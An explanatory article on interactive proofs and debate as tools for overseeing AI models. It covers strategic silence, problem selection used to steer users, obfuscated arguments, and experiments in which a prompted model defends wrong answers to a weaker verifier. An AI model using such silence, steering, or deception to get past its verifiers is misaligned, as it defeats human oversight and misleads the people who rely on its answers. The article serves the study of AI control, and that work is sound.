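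The drawback of this method is the amount of work the honest prover must do, which the proposal lists as an open problem. The general sum-check prover needs about 2^n steps for an n-bit certificate, so the method is practical only for certificates of a few dozen bits, unless the problem has structure that reduces the prover's work.

Requiring a unique answer prevents the AI from picking an unusually harmful solution, but the answer can still be harmful if ordinary solutions to the problem are. Christiano notes that if almost all cures for cancer also wiped out humanity, the first cure on the list would probably do so too.

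### Strategic silence

The AI can still refuse to answer, and what users can infer from its silence depends on how often it would withhold a proof of a true claim. Suppose they thought a claim was as likely to be true as false. If the AI proves 99% of true claims, its silence lowers the probability that this one is true to about 1%. If it proves only half of them, the probability falls to 33%, and if it proves none, the probability stays at 50%.

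An AI can also send a message by choosing which problems to answer. If it can solve 20 problems, it may answer any subset of them, so it has about a million patterns to choose from. It might solve the problems that lead its users towards one technology and fail at those that lead to safer alternatives. Every answer would be correct and unique, yet the AI would have influenced their plan. The 2022 proposal calls this a potentially fatal obstacle and suggests two partial remedies.

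Users who suspect an AI of withholding answers can stop running it, modify it, or compare it with other AIs on problems of known difficulty. But they have to predict which problems the AI should be able to solve, which is hard when it is much more capable than they are. The other AIs might also stay silent about the same problems.

The users can also decide in advance which question to ask after each possible response, and keep to that plan. Silence can then lead them only down paths they examined before the AI had any influence. According to the proposal, this may be a severe handicap, because the users would have to work out a complete and safe strategy without the AI's help.

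## Claims that depend on human judgement, and verifiers that are trained

Most of the claims so far have been precise mathematical statements. People also want AI models to establish claims that depend on what a competent reader would say, such as that a contract is fair or a summary is faithful. Nobody can write that reader's judgement down as a formula, so complexity theorists model the reader as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. A theorem relativises if it stays true when all parties can query the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, so a verifier that relies on human judgement can't simply use the protocols for PSPACE.

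### Why the algebra fails

Suppose an expert has judged four clauses of a contract, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary, and rejected only clause 10. If 1 means acceptable and 0 means rejected, the answers are 1, 1, 0 and 1. A prover could use the sum-check protocol to show that three clauses are acceptable, but at the end the verifier would need the value of a polynomial at a random point, such as x = 2, y = 3. The polynomial that extends these answers is 1 − x + xy, which is 5 at that point. The verifier can't ask the expert about clause (2, 3), because there is no such clause. It could compute the value as a weighted sum of the expert's answers, with weights 2, −3, −4 and 6. But it would need all four answers, and with those it could count the acceptable clauses without the prover.

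When a program can settle the claim, arithmetisation supplies the polynomial, but no protocol works for every claim about a black box. Suppose a box can answer 2^100 different questions, and a prover claims that every answer is "yes". If the claim is true, the honest prover convinces the verifier. If a single answer, at a random place, is "no", a cheating prover can still behave exactly as the honest one would if every answer were "yes". The verifier notices only if it asks the box that one question, and with a million questions the chance is about 8 × 10^−25. It therefore accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one. A computer could settle the claim in very little memory by asking every question in turn, so the claim lies in PSPACE relative to the box, but no single prover can establish it.

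The PCP theorem also fails when computations can consult a black box, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concludes that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Chen and colleagues cite this view as a motive for their work.

This rule of thumb applies when a person does the judging, and someone may yet find a useful exception. If a program can check the answers, algebraic methods are available again. A result that relativises may still be useless in practice. A box that everyone can query represents human judgement that nobody can spell out, but not the hunches of an AI model that can't explain them.

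### Two provers that compete

A second prover competing against the first can restore the lost power. In the example with 2^100 questions, the rival names the question whose answer is "no", and the verifier puts only that question to the box. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed overseeing AI models in this way, with two models debating in front of a human judge. For a formula with alternating quantifiers, one debater chooses values for the "there is" variables and the other chooses values for the "for all" variables. The verifier then evaluates the formula once. If that evaluation requires human judgement, it is an ordinary question that a person can answer.

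Competition has a similar effect for the larger classes:

| Claims | Provers that suffice for a fully specified claim | Provers that suffice when the claim involves a black box |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One | Two that compete |
| NEXP | Two that can't communicate | Two that compete, each open to cross-examination |
| RE | Two that can't communicate but share entanglement | Two that compete and can point into a table of unlimited size |

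In cross-examination, a debater asks its opponent several questions, and the opponent must answer each one without seeing its other answers. This forces the opponent to commit to one consistent story, much as a second isolated prover does. The last row is only of theoretical interest, because no computer can hold a table of unlimited size.

Debate can also be efficient. In the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater does about T log T work for a task that takes T steps, and the number of questions to people doesn't grow with T. Roughly, one debater writes out its reasoning, the other points to a step it disputes, and people judge that step. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power.

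But these guarantees cover only debates in which one side plays honestly. If both debaters try to mislead the verifier, the theorems give no bound. Debate thus replaces the assumption that the prover can't solve a hard problem with the assumption that it faces a truthful, equally capable opponent. Chen and colleagues doubt that this new assumption is realistic. If one AI model is far stronger than all others, the only evenly matched opponent may be a copy of it, and the two copies may have the same goals.

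The main objection to debate is that a dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw its opponent can't find. Suppose an argument has a million plausible steps and one of them is false. An honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong and still have only a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the false step.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, in which the second player estimates how likely the prover's statements are to be true instead of having to refute them. They prove that in equilibrium, when neither player can gain by changing its strategy, most of the prover's claims are correct. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists the conditions for this result. The conclusion must be stable, meaning that it doesn't depend on small errors in the estimates. The estimator also needs more computing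 power than the prover by a certain factor, and the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. These conditions are hardest to meet when the prover is the strongest system available.

### One prover and a few questions to a person

Chen and colleagues look for protocols that need no opponent, starting from an impossibility result. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) prove that no succinct argument can cover all computations that query a random oracle, even if the argument is interactive and only computationally sound.

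Checking a random sample of answers can miss a single false one that changes the output. Suppose a computation puts a million yes-or-no questions to a black box and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. A prover that falsifies one answer reverses the output, and a verifier that checks a thousand answers at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one.

Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust. A computation that uses the answers to ℓ questions is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most εℓ of those answers are wrong. A wrong answer may change which questions come next, but those later questions still receive correct answers unless they are among the εℓ exceptions.

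This condition must hold for every input, so even a majority vote fails it when the vote can be close. A contract that a single bad clause can ruin isn't robust either, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Asking more people corrects honest mistakes, but it doesn't stop a prover that concentrates its lies. Suppose 101 people judge each of 10,000 clauses. To hide one bad clause, the prover has to falsify only a majority of the answers about it, which is 51 of the 1,010,000 answers, or 0.005%. A verifier would have to check about 20,000 random answers before it could expect to find one of the 51, twice as many answers as there would be with one reader per clause. To prevent this, the redundancy would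 have to link different clauses, as an error-correcting code links different symbols. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn their suggestion into a general theory.

### Spot checks and checksums

For a robust computation whose questions don't depend on earlier answers, the statistically sound protocol works as follows.

1. The prover runs the computation and records every question and answer. The two parties then run an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier needs to read only a few entries of the record. This kind of proof guarantees only that the verifier will probably reject a record that is far from every acceptable one.
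2. The prover sends the entries that the verifier wants to read. The verifier puts the same questions to the person and compares the answers.
3. The prover uses a doubly-efficient interactive proof to show that these are the questions the computation would really have asked.

If the claim is false, the true record leads to the output "reject". Because the computation is robust, so does every record that differs from the true one in at most a fraction ε of the entries. The true record is therefore far from every record that leads to "accept", and the proof of proximity would probably expose the false claim. The prover can't avoid this by sending entries from a different record, because steps 2 and 3 compare the entries it sends with the true ones. Chen and colleagues set the error of each of the two proofs at 2^−(σ+2), which keeps the total error below 2^−σ.

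If later questions depend on earlier answers, step 3 involves the black box again, so the protocol needs a proof of proximity for each level of questions. Such a proof shows only that some record close to the true one would lead to the later questions. Many records may be close, and the prover could exploit this by picking one after learning which entries the verifier requests.

Checksums close the loophole, as they do in the protocol for long computations that use little memory. The prover sends one for each level of the record before any questioning, and at most one nearby record matches it. For records with at most one wrong entry, two numbers are enough: the sum of the entries, and the sum of each entry multiplied by its position. Two such records differ from each other in at most two places, say by a at position i and by b at position j. If their checksums agree, then

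a + b = 0 and ia + jb = 0, so a(i − j) = 0.

Since i and j are different positions, a and b must both be zero, and the records are the same.

The computationally sound protocol is simpler. The prover commits to the whole record with a Merkle tree and uses Kilian's protocol to show that the computation, run with the recorded answers, accepts. The verifier then opens 2/ε random entries and puts those questions to the person. If the prover can't find hash collisions and more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, all the checks miss them with probability at most

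(1 − ε)^(2/ε) < e^−2 ≈ 13.5%.

For ε = 1%, that takes 200 questions. With 2,759 questions, the chance of missing the false answers falls below 2^−40, whether the record has a million entries or a billion.

### Boxes that are polynomials

Chen and colleagues also consider a black box that is a low-degree polynomial and can be queried at any point in a field. In that case, the computation doesn't need to be robust, and the verifier queries the box only once.

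Suppose the box squares numbers, and the computation queries it on 3 and then 5. The prover commits to a polynomial G for the queries, with G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5, and a polynomial F for the answers. The honest choices are G(z) = 2z + 1 and F(z) = (2z + 1)². To claim that 26 is the square of 5, a prover has to use a different F, such as 5z² + 2z + 2, which is 9 at z = 1 and 26 at z = 2. The verifier picks a random point, say z = 4. The prover must open G(4) = 9 and F(4) = 90. The verifier queries the box on 9, gets 81 instead of 90, and rejects. The false F agrees with the honest one only at z = 1, so in a large field the verifier almost always catches the false answer.

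People can't answer questions at field points, so this protocol doesn't apply to human judgement. It suits a database better, since any table of zeros and ones extends to such a polynomial. Someone the verifier trusts would still have to evaluate the extension, which in general means reading the whole database. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards boxes that a simple machine learning model could imitate.

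### What protection against every prover costs

The table compares the four protocols. D is the number of layers in the computation, n the length of its input, and d the number of levels of questions. The figures omit constants, logarithmic factors and some security parameters. The statistically sound protocols have error 2^−σ, and the verifier in the third row has constant error.

| Setting | Soundness | Verifier's time | Questions to the box | Rounds |
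|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions independent of earlier answers | Statistical | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | D |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | Statistical | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust, questions may depend on earlier answers | Computational | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | Constant |
| Low-degree polynomial as the box | Computational | n | 1 | About log n |

The extra work for statistical soundness comes mainly from the term εℓD, which grows with the size of the record, and most of it is machine time. Take a computation with 100 million questions in one level, 100 layers and ε = 1%. For an error of 2^−40, the statistically sound verifier takes about four billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds, and puts about 4,000 questions to people. The computationally sound argument needs nearly as many questions for a similar error. Protection against every prover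 may therefore be practical if people's time is the scarce resource and the questions come in only a few levels. The omitted factors could change this conclusion, and Chen and colleagues list practical tests as future work.

These protocols define truth by the person's answers. If people make the same mistakes, the verifier accepts conclusions that rest on them. UK AISI lists systematic human error as an open problem for debate protocols, and using one prover instead of two doesn't remove it.

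The verifier also needs a description of the computation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. People often want an AI model to do a task because they don't know how to do it themselves. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any protocol could work without such a description.

### Training only the prover

When nobody can write down a suitable protocol, researchers can try to train one. The implications for a stronger prover depend on which party they train. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum train only the prover. Their self-proving models, introduced in 2024, answer a question and then prove to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct.

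In a simple case, a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. It can prove this by showing that 53 divides both numbers and that 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. The verifier only has to check the arithmetic, and no prover can make it accept a wrong answer.

Training affects only completeness, which Amit and colleagues measure as an average over a distribution of questions. A model may therefore give a correct answer but fail to prove it. Even a model far stronger than those in their experiments couldn't make the verifier accept a false claim more often than the soundness theorem allows. But the method covers only tasks for which someone has already designed an interactive proof.

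### Training the verifier as well

Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021. The prover, a neural network, sends one message, and a second network, the verifier, decides whether to accept. They hoped that training would lead to an equilibrium that is a valid proof system. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that equilibria correspond to valid proof systems only under narrow restrictions on the players' strategies. Without those restrictions, an equilibrium needn't be a valid proof system, or vice versa.

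In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained language models in such games over several rounds. The helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier more resistant to adversarial attacks. People with limited time also found the solutions easier to check, according to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026). These results show that a verifier can learn to resist the attacks it meets, which is much weaker than a bound that holds for all attacks.

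Hammond and Adam-Day let the two networks exchange many messages and change the objectives of the game. The verifier's objective is to minimise its error on the worst possible input, and the prover's is to get every claim accepted. The verifier must commit to a strategy before the prover chooses its own. They prove that a pair of strategies is a valid interactive proof exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of this game.

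The theorem covers every prover strategy that the game allows, but training doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Ordinary training reduces the average error on a sample of inputs, not the error on the worst input. It also tends to settle on strategies that are better only than similar ones. The theorem would not apply to a prover powerful enough to use strategies outside the allowed set.

Their first experiment used 10,000 graphs of about ten points each. The verifier was too small to tell all the pairs apart by itself, but with a prover's help it learned to classify them almost perfectly. It did this by picking a random point in one graph and asking the prover for a similar point in the other. This check works for typical random graphs but has no soundness guarantee. In the earlier example of a hexagon and two triangles, every point has two neighbours, each of which also has two neighbours,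 so any point the prover names will look similar even though the graphs aren't isomorphic.

In a second, harder experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day took Python solutions to programming problems and inserted a subtle bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. They trained both models over eight rounds on conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. Two protocols, one with a single prover and one with two separate provers, improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of this improvement may reflect a weak baseline, because a different training method made the lone verifier much more accurate.

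Hammond and Adam-Day also ran the trained models ten times on each test problem and counted the problems on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols reduced this number, but none to zero. The experiment gives little evidence about a prover much stronger than GPT-4o, since the verifier faced only provers from the same training. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety and add that it partly trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

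### When a person does the checking

Classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption. Suppose that a correctly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and that the person executes the check correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case every mistake ends in a pass, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

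1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by this number each time a check passes. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ. If the claim is false, the expected score never rises from one check to the next, so the chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. This holds even for a prover with unlimited power that adapts to everything it has seen.

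The result depends heavily on the kind of check. Suppose an AI model claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, and an organiser checks one requirement at random each time. If only one requirement is violated, a correct check has a 99% chance of missing it. With c = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the organiser needs 332 passes, while Zhang and colleagues allow for 20.

Checking the product of two matrices is much easier, because a random test can detect an error anywhere in the product. The reviewer multiplies the claimed product by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the result with what the two original matrices give for the same list. A wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly with probability 99.15%, five checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%. Multiplying the matrices in full would be an exact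 test, but it is more work for a person, and a reviewer who gets it right only 93.8% of the time may accept a wrong product with probability 6.2%. Both reliabilities are assumptions, and no people took part in the study.

The theorem holds against every prover, but c may depend on the prover. c must be a valid lower limit even when the prover words its answers to confuse the reader. If a very persuasive model reduced c to 50% in the matrix example, five passes would leave a 24% chance of accepting a wrong product. Measurements with weaker models can't rule this out. One remedy is to let a program do the arithmetic, so nothing the prover writes affects the check.

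### When a language model does the checking

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, use ordinary language models as both prover and verifier, without training them for either role. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim, and the exchange lasts up to twelve turns. They do not claim that the method is formally sound.

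Zhang and colleagues analysed runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
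| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

Acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 12 for the GPT-5.4 pair, the best case, but was no evidence of correctness for the Claude pair on the harder questions. In a protocol with a soundness error of 2^−40, acceptance multiplies the odds by about a trillion if the honest prover always succeeds. A verifier that doesn't understand the subject may challenge only the parts it can follow.

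In these runs the prover was mostly trying to give correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to the GPQA questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. The verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When the instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence had to stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

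Like published attacks on a hard problem, these percentages are only lower limits on what a prover can achieve. A better deceiver, or one trained against this verifier, might succeed far more often. The percentages are also averages over questions, so repeating the test may not reduce them. If the verifier had an independent 9.1% chance of error each time it judged any question, requiring two acceptances would lower the rate to 0.8%. But if it always fails on the same 18 questions because it lacks the knowledge to find the flaw in the argument, the rate will stay at 9.1% however often it repeats the test.
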